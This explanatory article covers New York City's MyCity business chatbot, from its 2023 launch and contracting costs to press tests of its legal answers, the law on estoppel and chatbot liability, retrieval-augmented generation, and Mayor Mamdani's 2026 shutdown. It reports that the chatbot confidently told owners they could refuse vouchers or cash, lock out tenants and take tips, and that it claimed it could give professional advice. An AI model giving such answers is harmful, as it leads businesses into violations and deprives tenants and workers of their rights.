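# New York City's MyCity AI chatbot and its shutdown by Mayor Mamdani

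## What the MyCity chatbot was

The MyCity chatbot was an AI tool that answered business owners' questions on MyCity, New York City's online portal for public services. It was online from autumn 2023 to early February 2026. On 28 January 2026, four weeks into his term, Mayor Zohran Mamdani was explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's budget when reporters pressed him to name something he would cut, and he named the chatbot. He said it was "functionally unusable" and cost about half a million dollars, according to the transcript that accompanies the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Details “Adams Budget Crisis”* (2026). His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, confirmed that the city would take it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and it was offline by 4 February. The closure drew attention despite its small size because the chatbot had sometimes advised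 businesses, under the city's own name, to break the law. Mamdani had also made it a symbol of waste under his predecessor, Eric Adams, a reporter observed in City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### MyCity and the agency behind it

Adams campaigned in 2021 on the idea that New Yorkers were leaving billions of dollars in public services unclaimed because applying was too complicated and slow. In January 2022, his first month as mayor, he merged the city's technology agencies into the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). He appointed Matthew Fraser, a former police department technology official, to run OTI and assigned the office to build MyCity.

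The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), by the city's elected Comptroller, describes how low-income families had to fill out a separate application for each city program, even though the programs ask for much of the same information. Families sometimes also lost a day's pay to attend an interview. MyCity was meant to offer one application and one check of documents for many benefits. Agencies would share data and tell people what else they might qualify for, and a "digital wallet" would hold the benefits.

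The city delivered much less than that. The portal opened in March 2023 with an online application for child care subsidies, and OTI later added sections for businesses and job seekers. The auditors judged that only the child care section improved on what New Yorkers already had, and that the others mostly sent people to older city websites. OTI rejected this in a written reply published with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), arguing that MyCity was a platform to be extended in phases and had never been meant to replace other agencies' sites. It pointed to more than 150,000 child care applications and renewals, and said that about 81 percent of child care applications now came through the portal. Those numbers are substantial for one service, but the auditors' view is more convincing because Adams had introduced the portal in a video as a single place to find services, apply for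 them and track the result.

### The announcement of October 2023

The chatbot was part of MyCity's business section, which OTI built with the Department of Small Business Services, the agency that helps firms with permits, financing and advice. Council Member Julie Menin had sponsored a law in 2022 for a one-stop business portal, and the department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, had been pressing OTI for something better than the existing sites.

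Adams presented the chatbot on 16 October 2023, alongside a 37-step AI Action Plan for governing the city's own use of AI. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the chatbot would instantly give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages, on topics including how to comply with regulations and avoid violations and fines.

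The officials went further on stage, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event. Kim called the chatbot "your new executive assistant" and said owners would never again have to go from page to page. He asked it how to start a restaurant and got a list of steps, with licenses, permits and links. Adams said the open internet was full of misinformation, but people could rely on the chatbot's answers because the city had limited it to material known to be accurate. However, a chatbot can draw on accurate pages and still write an incorrect answer.

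The city labeled both the business site and the chatbot as beta, meaning it had released them to the public while still testing them. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) notes that before the first press reports of errors, the chatbot's page also warned that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased" content. OTI never removed the beta label, and in 2025 its officials told the New York City Comptroller's auditors that they had no plans to.

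Anyone could use the chatbot, though at first only in English. Adams said other languages would follow. Fraser expected a similar bot to eventually answer calls from people who only wanted information, which made up more than 70 percent of calls to 311, the city's line for non-emergency questions and complaints.

Use of the chatbot stayed modest. In September 2024, Fraser told the City Council that more than 141,000 people had visited the business site and more than 19,000 had asked the chatbot a question. His testimony is in *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024) on citymeetings.nyc, a website of public-meeting transcripts. In July and August 2025, after OTI had widened the chatbot's scope from business to city services in general, it received a little over 2,200 questions, or about 35 a day in a city of more than eight million people.

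### Who built it

When a reporter at the launch asked who had made the chatbot, Fraser credited an internal team with outside partners, and said the interface came through Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI. The NYC Department of Small Business Services' *MyCity Business FAQ* named Microsoft's Azure AI technology and OpenAI's ChatGPT framework. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, which rents computing power and ready-made AI to customers. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbot used an outside company's model to turn web pages supplied by New York into answers.

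A contractor, Nuvalence, also worked on the chatbot. Its co-founder, Rakesh Malhotra, said at a panel in March 2024 that the company had partnered with Kim's office on the tool. In a recording quoted by The Markup, he said Kim's team had asked "How do we get to yes?" in every conversation and had treated concerns as things to work through without slowing down.

The chatbot's full cost is hard to establish. Reporters asked about it twice at the launch. Fraser answered that running costs would depend on use and promised to follow up on what the city had already spent. In April 2024, *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (Shibu, 2024) cited an ABC report that OTI had spent about $600,000 to build the basis of the system. The Markup could not establish what maintenance cost. Mamdani said the chatbot "was costing" half a million dollars, which could mean money already spent or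 a continuing expense, and how much closing it could save depends on which he meant.

Microsoft's share is also unclear. Brennan (2024) noted that the city bought from Microsoft under a master agreement that was not in the public record. Her testimony to the City Council, *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City’s Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, given for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also pointed to an OTI report that listed the model's training data as "proprietary to the vendor".

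### The main dates

- **January 2022:** Adams creates OTI and announces MyCity.
- **March 2023:** The portal opens with child care applications.
- **September 2023:** The chatbot goes online, by the City Comptroller's dating.
- **16 October 2023:** Adams announces it to the public.
- **29 March 2024:** The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, publish the first report of its errors.
- **March 2025:** OTI extends the chatbot to content from 311.
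- **30 December 2025:** The City Comptroller publishes the audit of MyCity.
- **28 January 2026:** Mamdani singles out the chatbot as a saving.
- **4 February 2026:** The Markup reports that it is offline.

The two launch dates are probably compatible, because the site seems to have gone live quietly some weeks before the ceremony. Fraser told the Council that the business portal had opened in September 2023. At the October event, Shaw-naé Dixon, a Staten Island restaurant owner whom Kim had invited to speak, said she was already using the site every day.

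### What MyCity cost, and who did the work

Even at $600,000, the chatbot would be well under one percent of what the city spent on MyCity. The total drew little attention outside New York, but it had been controversial locally since the portal's first months because OTI had originally said its own staff would build the portal.

Civic technologists praised that plan. But 14 firms held 31 contracts worth more than $3.4 million by May 2023, according to Gotham Gazette's *Civic Tech Experts Question Mayor Adams' Decision to Contract Out*. OTI's next public count, in citymeetings.nyc's *Contract details and spending for MyCity development* (2024), was 67 contracts and about $60 million. Fraser said the total included older data systems that OTI had since folded into the project. In *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark*, a New York Focus investigation, Groz (2025)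 found that companies had invoiced more than $100 million, of which the city had already spent nearly $70 million on at least 43 contractors.

These totals do not all measure the same thing, so the climb from $3.4 million was less sudden than it looks. The last total is the most useful. The New York City Comptroller reported in an audit that, by October 2025, OTI had spent more than $100 million through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors and was asking for about $81 million more. OTI disputed all seven of the audit's recommendations but not that total.

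How OTI chose its vendors also drew criticism. More than $73 million of the invoices that Groz counted came through "delivery orders", purchases under standing agreements that have no spending cap and that agencies often do not register with the Comptroller. Most of the other contractors won noncompetitive awards reserved for businesses owned by women or minorities. But Fraser told the Council that the vendors on these smaller contracts had responded to requests for proposals, and that OTI had deliberately divided the work among such businesses rather than sign one very large contract.

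Critics of the outsourcing wanted different things. Noel Hidalgo of the civic technology group BetaNYC, who had advised Adams's transition team on the portal, was disappointed that the city had not given its internal teams the resources for the work. Other technologists told Gotham Gazette that ACCESS NYC, an existing city website where people check their eligibility for benefits, already had the open-source foundations that MyCity needed. A former city technology manager said that contractors were not inherently the wrong choice, or even the more expensive one, but that the city had to keep the ability to maintain the system itself. Brennan, using the chatbot as her example, argued more broadly that outsourcing drains public agencies of skilled workers and lets companies invoke trade secrecy when their systems fail.

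OTI's explanation for using contractors changed somewhat over time. In 2023 a spokesperson said the agency had supplemented its own talent with outside expertise to get a better product. By September 2024 OTI cited a staff shortage. Fraser testified that it had lost more than 350 employees since January 2022 and had not filled the vacancies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and challenges of MyCity portal* (2024). OTI was protecting staffing in cybersecurity and public safety, and bringing in contractors to keep software development on schedule. In its reply to the audit, the agency conceded that a larger in-house team would have been better and that there had been "staffing challenges since the beginning".

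A loss on that scale is a good reason to hire contractors but doesn't excuse failing to keep track of them, and the audit is more damaging on this point than the earlier complaints. OTI paid one firm, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors wrote that despite many months of requests, OTI produced no evidence that the firm had delivered them. OTI replied that it had hired the firm only for high-level direction in the summer of 2022, that the contracts allowed it to drop or replace some items, and that later consultants had drawn up the detailed plans. The auditors answered that they had found no change orders removing anything from the contracts, only orders that added work and raised the price.

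Fraser had also assured the Council that city employees were involved throughout, so the city could run MyCity with its own staff if it had to. More than a year later, OTI was still asking for money to hire 24 full-time employees in place of 16 consultants.

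## What the chatbot told businesses, and what the law says

Reporters at The Markup ran the first outside tests of the chatbot, asking it ordinary questions about tenants, staff and payment and comparing its answers with the law. They published the results on 29 March 2024 with THE CITY and Documented, a newsroom that covers New York's immigrant communities. The technology site HackerNoon later reposted the full article under the title *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026).

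### The Markup's tests

The reporters worded their questions much as a busy owner would. The chatbot answered no to both "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" and "do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance?" Section 8 is a federal program that pays part of the rent for low-income tenants. The chatbot also said that a restaurant could refuse cash, that no regulations covered telling staff about schedule changes, that a funeral business could conceal its prices, and that a boss could take a cut of workers' tips. It made similar errors when asked questions in other languages.

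The Markup showed these results to Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC. When Black tried the chatbot herself, it also falsely told her that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant and that there were no restrictions on how much rent a landlord could charge. She said that if the city could not run the tool responsibly and accurately, it should take it down.

The chatbot did not always give the same answer to the same question. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members then asked separately, it told all of them that landlords did not. After The Markup's article came out, Quartz got the correct answer to one of the voucher questions but much the same wrong answer as The Markup on tips. Patrick Tyrrell, a tenant lawyer, asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make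 repairs, and the chatbot told him no. The Markup then asked the question twice in his exact words and got two very different responses.

All ten people who asked the question got a wrong answer, which is strong evidence that the chatbot usually got it wrong at the time. If the chatbot had been right even a quarter of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers out of ten would have been only about 6 percent. But the check covered a single question, so it doesn't show how the chatbot did on other topics or in other weeks.

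The Markup's investigation did not measure how often the chatbot was wrong. The reporters chose the questions, and the article gives no count of how many they asked or how many answers were correct. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for OTI, replied that the chatbot had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". Both her claim and The Markup's findings could be true, since a chatbot can answer most questions about permits correctly and still get the law on evictions wrong.

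There is also no documented case of an owner acting on a wrong answer, though The Markup acknowledged that it was hard to know whether anyone had. The closest report came from Andrew Rigie, who runs the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a group that represents restaurants and bars. A business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies, and he had seen errors himself. But that owner had noticed the problem, and someone who trusted a wrong answer would have had no reason to report it.

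Other newsrooms soon found errors too. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported tests by the Associated Press in which the chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut off dreadlocks. It also said that businesses could put their trash in black bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted two of the city's main waste policies. It said that a restaurant could serve cheese nibbled by a rodent if it first assessed the damage and informed customers. The employment answers were more dangerous than the cheese answer because an owner could plausibly believe them.

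### Seven answers and the rules they misstated

The table compares seven of the wrong answers with the law as of December 2026. It takes the voucher rule from the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination* (2023) and the cash rule from the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 34* (2020). The New York State Unified Court System's *Illegal Eviction Law* contains the text of the city code on lockouts, and the New York State Senate publishes the penalties in the parallel state law.

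| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule and its main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept them | Landlords may not refuse tenants because they pay with a voucher. The exceptions are a room in a home where the owner or a relative lives, and an unadvertised unit in a one- or two-family building where the owner or a relative lives. Neither exception covers a unit that receives public assistance. | Up to $250,000 for a willful violation, plus uncapped damages to the tenant |
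| Refusing cash | A restaurant may go cash-free | Stores and food businesses must take cash. They may refuse bills over $20, and cash for phone, mail or internet orders unless the customer pays on the premises. A business with a free machine that turns cash into a prepaid card is exempt. | Up to $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal without a court order or a government order to vacate, once the occupant has a lease or has lived there lawfully for 30 days | A class A misdemeanor, plus $1,000 to $10,000 per violation |
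| Rent levels | No restrictions | Rent stabilization limits increases in about a million apartments. Many other apartments have no fixed cap. | Repayment of the excess, tripled unless the owner proves it was not willful |
| Schedule changes | No regulations | The city's Fair Workweek Law requires fast-food chains to give 14 days' notice of schedules and to pay extra for later changes. Retailers with at least 20 employees must give 72 hours' notice. Most other employers are exempt. | Up to $500 per worker for a first violation and more for repeats, plus money owed to the workers |
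| Funeral prices | A business may conceal them | The federal Funeral Rule requires funeral homes to give prices by telephone and an itemized list in person. It does not cover businesses that sell only goods, such as caskets. | More than $50,000 per violation |
| Minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 when reporters asked in April 2024, and $17 since January 2026. Restaurants may count some tips toward it. | The unpaid wages with interest, and an equal sum in damages unless the employer proves good faith |

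The chatbot's answers were wrong in different ways. Its answer on rent was roughly true of apartments outside rent stabilization, and its answer on schedules was true of many employers other than fast-food chains and large retailers, but it gave both answers as if they applied to everyone. Its answer on cash was false for almost any restaurant with a dining room. The chatbot wrote, "There are no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash," four years after the City Council had passed such a requirement.

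The wage answer was out of date. The minimum wage in New York City was $15 when the chatbot went online, and it rose to $16 at the start of 2024. In early April, a news report carried by ThePrint found the chatbot still giving the old figure. Entrepreneur got the same answer that week, although some of the replies The Markup had reported had been corrected by then. An owner who paid a full-time worker $15 an hour for all of 2024 would have owed about $2,080 in back wages, and possibly the same amount in damages.

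Landlords who followed the chatbot's answer on lockouts risked the most serious penalty, because an illegal lockout is a class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to 364 days in jail. The law also covers more people than The Markup's short account suggested. It protects anyone who has lawfully occupied a home for 30 days or has signed a lease, so a tenant with a lease is protected from the first night. State law also requires an owner who knows of an illegal lockout to let the occupant back in on request.

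Funerals are subject to both the federal rule and New York City's administrative code, which has a subchapter on information about funeral costs.

The chatbot's claim that rents had no restrictions was already wrong in March 2024, and the state added more restrictions that April. Its "good cause" eviction law lets tenants in many unregulated apartments challenge steep rent increases as unreasonable. An increase is presumed unreasonable if it exceeds 10 percent or inflation plus 5 percentage points, whichever is lower. The law exempts small landlords and newer buildings, among others.

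### Vouchers and cash since 2024

New York State and New York City each ban landlords from refusing tenants who pay with vouchers. The city enacted its ban in 2008. On 5 March 2026 a state appellate court held the state ban unconstitutional, according to the law firm Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026). The landlord in the case, an Ithaca company, argued that Section 8 would force it to submit to inspections that amounted to warrantless searches. By August, landlords in New York City were using the ruling to challenge the city's law as well, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026).

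The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the ruling on 23 November 2026. Chief Judge Rowan Wilson called the landlords' theory "extraordinary and unprecedented", according to Brand (2026) in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*. The decision concerned the state law, but the challenge to the city's law had drawn on the ruling it reversed.

The chatbot's answer was therefore wrong in 2024 and still is. It also concerned one of the city's most common housing disputes. About 123,000 households in New York City use Section 8, Brand reports, and more than 60,000 use CityFHEPS, the city's own voucher program. Over five years, people reported more than 1,500 brokers and brokerages to the city's human rights commission for allegedly refusing tenants with vouchers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani Takes Aim at Repeat Offenders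 in NYC's Housing Market* (2026). In the 2026 fiscal year, the commission ran 272 tests for such discrimination and filed 54 complaints. Mamdani announced that the commission would also start referring repeat offenders to the state agency that licenses brokers.

A landlord who believed the chatbot and told brokers not to consider voucher holders could have been responsible for what the brokers did, too. The NYC Commission on Human Rights holds owners accountable for anyone who helps process rental applications, including brokers they do not employ. The commission also treats subtler practices as violations, such as keeping a separate list of apartments for voucher holders or requiring them to find a guarantor.

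The cash rule has become stricter. A statewide version took effect on 21 March 2026 (Gleason and DeWitz, *Cash is Back*, 2026), with the same exceptions and maximum penalties as the city's (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). In May the city's consumer agency closed a loophole that some businesses had been using. Under its guidance, a coffee shop breaks the law if it makes customers at the counter pay through an app, as does a parking garage that takes only app payments from drivers on site (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Guidance for Food Stores and Retail Establishments*, 2026).

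The agency acknowledged that its earlier interpretations might have treated some of these arrangements as exempt. Official advice written by people can therefore also change, and businesses that followed it may have to change their practices. But the agency announced its new interpretation publicly, gave its reasons and encouraged businesses to review their practices, while an owner who got a wrong answer from the chatbot would have received no such notice.

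### A restaurant that stops taking cash

This hypothetical case uses only real rules. A restaurant owner wants to stop taking cash, for sensible reasons. In the New York Post's *Parlor meltdown over ‘cashless’ crackdown*, Rigie argued that going cashless could help small businesses operate and make customers and workers feel safer during the pandemic. The head of the state restaurant association said that keeping no cash on site also made theft less likely. The owner asks the chatbot whether going cashless is allowed, and it replies, as it did to The Markup, "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free." The owner then puts a "cards only" sign in the window.

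The city can bring a case based on a no-cash sign alone. Under the rules in New York City Department of Consumer Affairs' *Notice of Adoption* (2020), a sign refusing cash creates a presumption that the business is breaking the law, as does an employee telling a customer that the restaurant won't take it. The department wrote the rules this way because sending inspectors to make test purchases would have cost too much.

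The owner can rebut the presumption at a hearing with evidence that the restaurant accepted cash or that one of the exceptions applied. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer would not be enough, because it would only explain why the restaurant refused cash.

The department's schedule sets the fine at $750 for a first violation, or $1,000 if the owner doesn't respond. A second violation within two years costs $1,350 and a third costs $1,500, so an owner who lost three cases would owe $3,600. The schedule has no lower amount for an owner who acted in good faith. These are small sums for many restaurants, but a chain can owe much more. Van Leeuwen, an ice cream company, faced $12,750 in fines across its New York City shops when the rule was about a year old, well before the chatbot existed.

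The owner is unlikely to get the city to cancel the fine or pay for it. American courts have long held, with few exceptions, that a person who follows mistaken official advice bears the consequences.

### Why bad advice rarely binds a government

The legal argument for canceling the fine is estoppel, a doctrine that stops a party from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably relied on it. Estoppel is a familiar defense between private parties, but it nearly always fails against a government.

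The leading federal case is Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1990. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much from other work. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office gave him out-of-date information, orally and on an old form, and he took on extra hours driving a school bus. The government then withheld six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorized them, even if a government employee gave the wrong advice.

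Richmond's case was more sympathetic than the restaurant owner's in one way, since he had asked a person whose job included answering such questions. But the Court ruled only on claims for public money and declined to decide whether estoppel could ever succeed against the federal government in other kinds of cases. The restaurant owner would be contesting a city fine, so New York's own case law is more relevant.

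New York law also gives little protection to people who rely on the city's mistakes. In the 1980s, because of an unclear city map, the Department of Buildings approved a 31-story apartment tower on East 96th Street in Manhattan, although the zoning rules allowed only 19 stories on part of the site. The department noticed the error only after much of the tower was up, and ordered the builder to stop. In Parkview Associates v. City of New York (1988), the Court of Appeals held that the city could enforce the limit despite having issued the permit. It added that a developer making reasonable inquiries would have found the correct boundary in the written zoning rules. The owner eventually had to remove the top 12 floors.

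If a formal building permit did not bind the city, a chatbot's answer is unlikely to. The cases differ, because Parkview was about whether the city could enforce a rule from then on, whereas a fine punishes what the owner did while the city was telling them it was legal. That seems a stronger ground for leniency. But Parkview's reasoning about diligence counts against the restaurant, because anyone could have looked up the cash law.

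The exceptions are narrow:

- **Misconduct by officials.** New York courts allow estoppel in the rarest cases, usually where officials committed fraud or something close to it. In Bender v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation (1976), the Court of Appeals accepted that a public body could lose a procedural defense if its wrongful or negligent conduct had misled someone entitled to rely on it. Later courts have read the case narrowly.
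- **Criminal charges.** A state may not convict people for doing what its own officials told them they could do. In Cox v. Louisiana (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a protest leader for demonstrating near a courthouse, because the police had given permission for the spot. New York's penal law has a related defense for people who rely on an official interpretation, but only one from a body with the power to administer, enforce or interpret the law in question.

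The second exception could in theory help a landlord charged over a lockout. However, the chatbot belonged to a technology agency and a small business agency, neither of which enforces eviction law. It is also unclear whether a court would treat a language model's text as anyone's interpretation. Even a successful defense would protect the landlord only from the criminal charge, and the tenant could still sue.

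The owner could instead pay the fine and sue the city for negligence. In McLean v. City of New York (2009), the Court of Appeals confirmed that a city is not liable for acts that involve official discretion. For more routine acts, it is liable only if it owed a special duty to the person harmed, beyond its duty to the public. One way to prove this duty requires direct contact with the city's agents and justified reliance on what they undertook to do. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot conversation is direct contact, but reliance would be hard to prove.

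The city made conflicting statements about whether business owners could rely on the chatbot. Adams had told owners that they could trust the answers, and the city described the chatbot on its page as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". On the same page, the city warned of incorrect content and suggested checking answers against the links provided, although The Markup found that answers often came without links. The city later added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. An owner who had saved that exchange would have a stronger case than most but would probably still lose.

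There are good reasons for the general rule. If a mistaken answer could bind a city, any employee or chatbot could in effect repeal a law that elected representatives had passed. The people protected by the law, who are customers without bank accounts in the restaurant's case and voucher holders looking for a home in the landlord's, would lose a right through a conversation they took no part in. Justice Anthony Kennedy added in Richmond that agencies facing liability for their advice would give less of it.

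The opposing argument is about fairness, and it is stronger for a chatbot than for a clerk. The city put the tool online, encouraged business owners to use it, and was the only party that could correct it. Jevin West, a University of Washington professor who studies misinformation, told Offenhartz that people place a different level of trust in government, and that officials should consider the harm to someone who follows bad advice. The rule against estoppel protects the public from an official's mistake, but it also means the city faced little risk in court for leaving the chatbot online.

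### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada, a private company in a similar position, lost a case over its chatbot's advice. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travelers could apply for the lower fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

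Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that the claim met every requirement.

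Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the company had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees the total came to C$812.02.

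The two approaches differ most over who has to check the information. In Parkview, the court expected the developer to look past a city permit to the zoning text, while the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to click on a link. One reason for the difference is that Air Canada's error concerned its own prices, so the airline was free to honor what its chatbot said. New York City could not have done the same without letting a restaurant break a law that protects other people. The city could enforce the cash rule and still compensate the owner with money damages, but New York's law on special duties makes such damages very difficult to win.

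People have perhaps made too much of Moffatt as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision, and Rivers decided it on written submissions without an oral hearing. Air Canada also argued poorly, relying on contract terms without providing the contract and offering no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, whereas the MyCity chatbot had one from early on. A company with a clear disclaimer and a better-argued case might do better before another court or tribunal.

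Moffatt also had proof, a screenshot of the chatbot's reply that the airline did not dispute. A New York business owner would have needed one too, because the MyCity chatbot could give a different answer the next time. The city also told users on the chatbot's page that it would delete the data within 30 days, apart from reviewing questions to improve the answers.

At the panel in March 2024, Kim, the small business commissioner and one of the chatbot's sponsors, brought up the airline's mistake in the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup, because a government could not risk losing people's trust even once. He meant this as a standard for the city to meet. The city was also unlikely to be held liable as Air Canada was, so a New York business that relied on its chatbot would probably have recovered nothing.

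### The case for and against automated legal guidance

Two law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, had been studying this problem before the MyCity chatbot existed. Their article *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) looked at online tools that federal agencies use to explain the law to the public. One was the Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers questions and then tells them, for example, whether they can claim a deduction. Another was Emma, a chatbot on the US immigration service's website.

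They take the case for such tools seriously. Tax and immigration law are too complicated for most people to read, and few can pay a professional to do it for them. Agencies receive more questions than their staff can answer. An automated tool is available at any hour, costs little for each additional user, and can turn pages of rules into a reply people can act on. Kim and Adams made much the same case for the MyCity chatbot.

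Blank and Osofsky's main criticism is that these tools present complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law or pointing out what has been left out. They call this "simplexity". Government leaflets have always done this to some extent, but they argue that an automated tool does it more persuasively because its answer is immediate, seems to address the user's own situation, and often comes without qualifications. The simplified answer sometimes favors the user and sometimes leads them to pay money they did not owe.

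They also object that this divides the public by wealth. People who can afford advisers get advice based on the statute itself, and an adviser's formal opinion can help protect them from penalties. Everyone else depends on the free tool and generally cannot use its answer as a defense if it is wrong. The same division would apply in New York, where a large landlord has a lawyer who knows the voucher rules, while the owner of one small building may have only the city's website.

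Blank and Osofsky's criticism fits some of the MyCity chatbot's errors better than others. The answers on rent and schedules look like simplexity, since they left out exceptions and were true only for some people. But Blank and Osofsky were writing mainly about tools whose answers officials had written or approved in advance, so an official had decided how to simplify the law. No official had decided to tell restaurants that they could refuse cash. A tool that composes new text for each question has the problems they describe and can also state things that nobody in the agency believes.

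The chatbot may have helped some owners despite its errors. Without it, an owner who couldn't afford a lawyer would have had to search many web pages, call 311 or guess, and those methods produce mistakes too. Nobody has measured how owners would have done without the chatbot. But where an answer can lead to an eviction or a large penalty, a confident wrong answer is probably worse than none, because it gives the owner a reason to stop looking.

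Blank and Osofsky would let agencies keep using automated guidance, but want them to be clearer about its limits, review it regularly and be fairer to users who rely on it. In 2022 they wrote a report on the subject for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The conference then recommended, among other things, that agencies consider whether relying on such a tool in good faith should protect a user from penalties.

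New York could have adopted a version of this for the chatbot. The cash rule would have stayed in force, and an owner who had a record of the chatbot's wrong answer would have had to start taking cash but would not have paid the $750 fine. This would have answered most of the objections to estoppel, because no customer would have lost a right and no clerk or chatbot would have changed the law. It would also have given the city a financial reason to find errors quickly. It would have helped much less with housing, because waiving a fine does not give an apartment back to a tenant the landlord has already turned away.

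## How the chatbot came to give wrong answers

Adams had promised that the chatbot would answer from the city's own web pages. In at least one recorded case it did so and still told an employer to break the law. The likely reason is that in such chatbots, one program finds text that resembles the question and another writes an answer from it, but neither reliably checks whether the text answers the question. The city published little about the chatbot's design, so part of this explanation is based on how similar systems usually work.

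### From a question to an answer

Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. On its own, a language model answers from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date and contain little about one city's permit rules. With RAG, the system finds text relevant to each question and gives it to the model.

Before users ask anything, developers choose the documents, and a program splits them into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user types a question, the same model turns it into a list, and the system compares that list with the passages' lists.

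The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p, each a list of n numbers, it is:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

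Suppose each list had only three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns tips, pay and trash. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a simple meaning. A question about taking workers' tips might be (2, 1, 0), a passage on reporting tips (2, 2, 0), and a passage on trash collection (0, 1, 2). For the passage on reporting tips, the top line is 2×2 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 6 and the bottom line is √5 × √8, or about 6.32, so the score is about 0.95. The trash passage scores 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2, so the system would choose the passage on reporting tips.

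That is a sensible choice if the collection holds nothing better. But the score measures only whether two texts share a subject. A passage forbidding employers to take tips and one allowing it would use nearly the same words, so they could get nearly the same score. And if the right passage is missing, one on a related subject will rank first.

The system then gives the language model the question, the highest-scoring passages and standing instructions, such as to answer only from those passages. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Other software may add links to the source pages, and filters may block abusive messages or off-topic questions. These filters check what a message is about, so a false statement about business law can pass through.

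### What the city disclosed about the design

| Step | Evidence for the MyCity chatbot |
|---|---|
| Choosing documents | Documented: MyCity Business pages at first, and articles from 311 as well from March 2025 |
| Splitting them into passages | Inferred |
| Turning text into numbers and ranking passages | Inferred |
| Writing the answer | Documented: a model from OpenAI, running on Microsoft's Azure |
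| Adding links | Documented, although many answers came without any |
| Filtering | Partly documented: OTI monitored misuse, and the chatbot turned away questions as off topic, but the method is not public |

*Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), by the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), gives the fullest official description of the chatbot. The report, part of the annual reporting that city law requires, describes the chatbot as producing "text responses with references" based on the city's business and general MyCity information. OTI upgraded the language model during 2024 to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's newer models. The report lists Microsoft and the consulting firm EY as vendors.

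That description fits retrieval. So does a Microsoft spokesperson's statement to Offenhartz that the company was working with the city to ensure that answers were accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". In the industry, "grounded" usually means based on supplied text. The city's page described the chatbot as "trained" to provide official information, which could mean that the city had altered the model itself. This is less likely, because OTI listed the training data as proprietary to the vendor.

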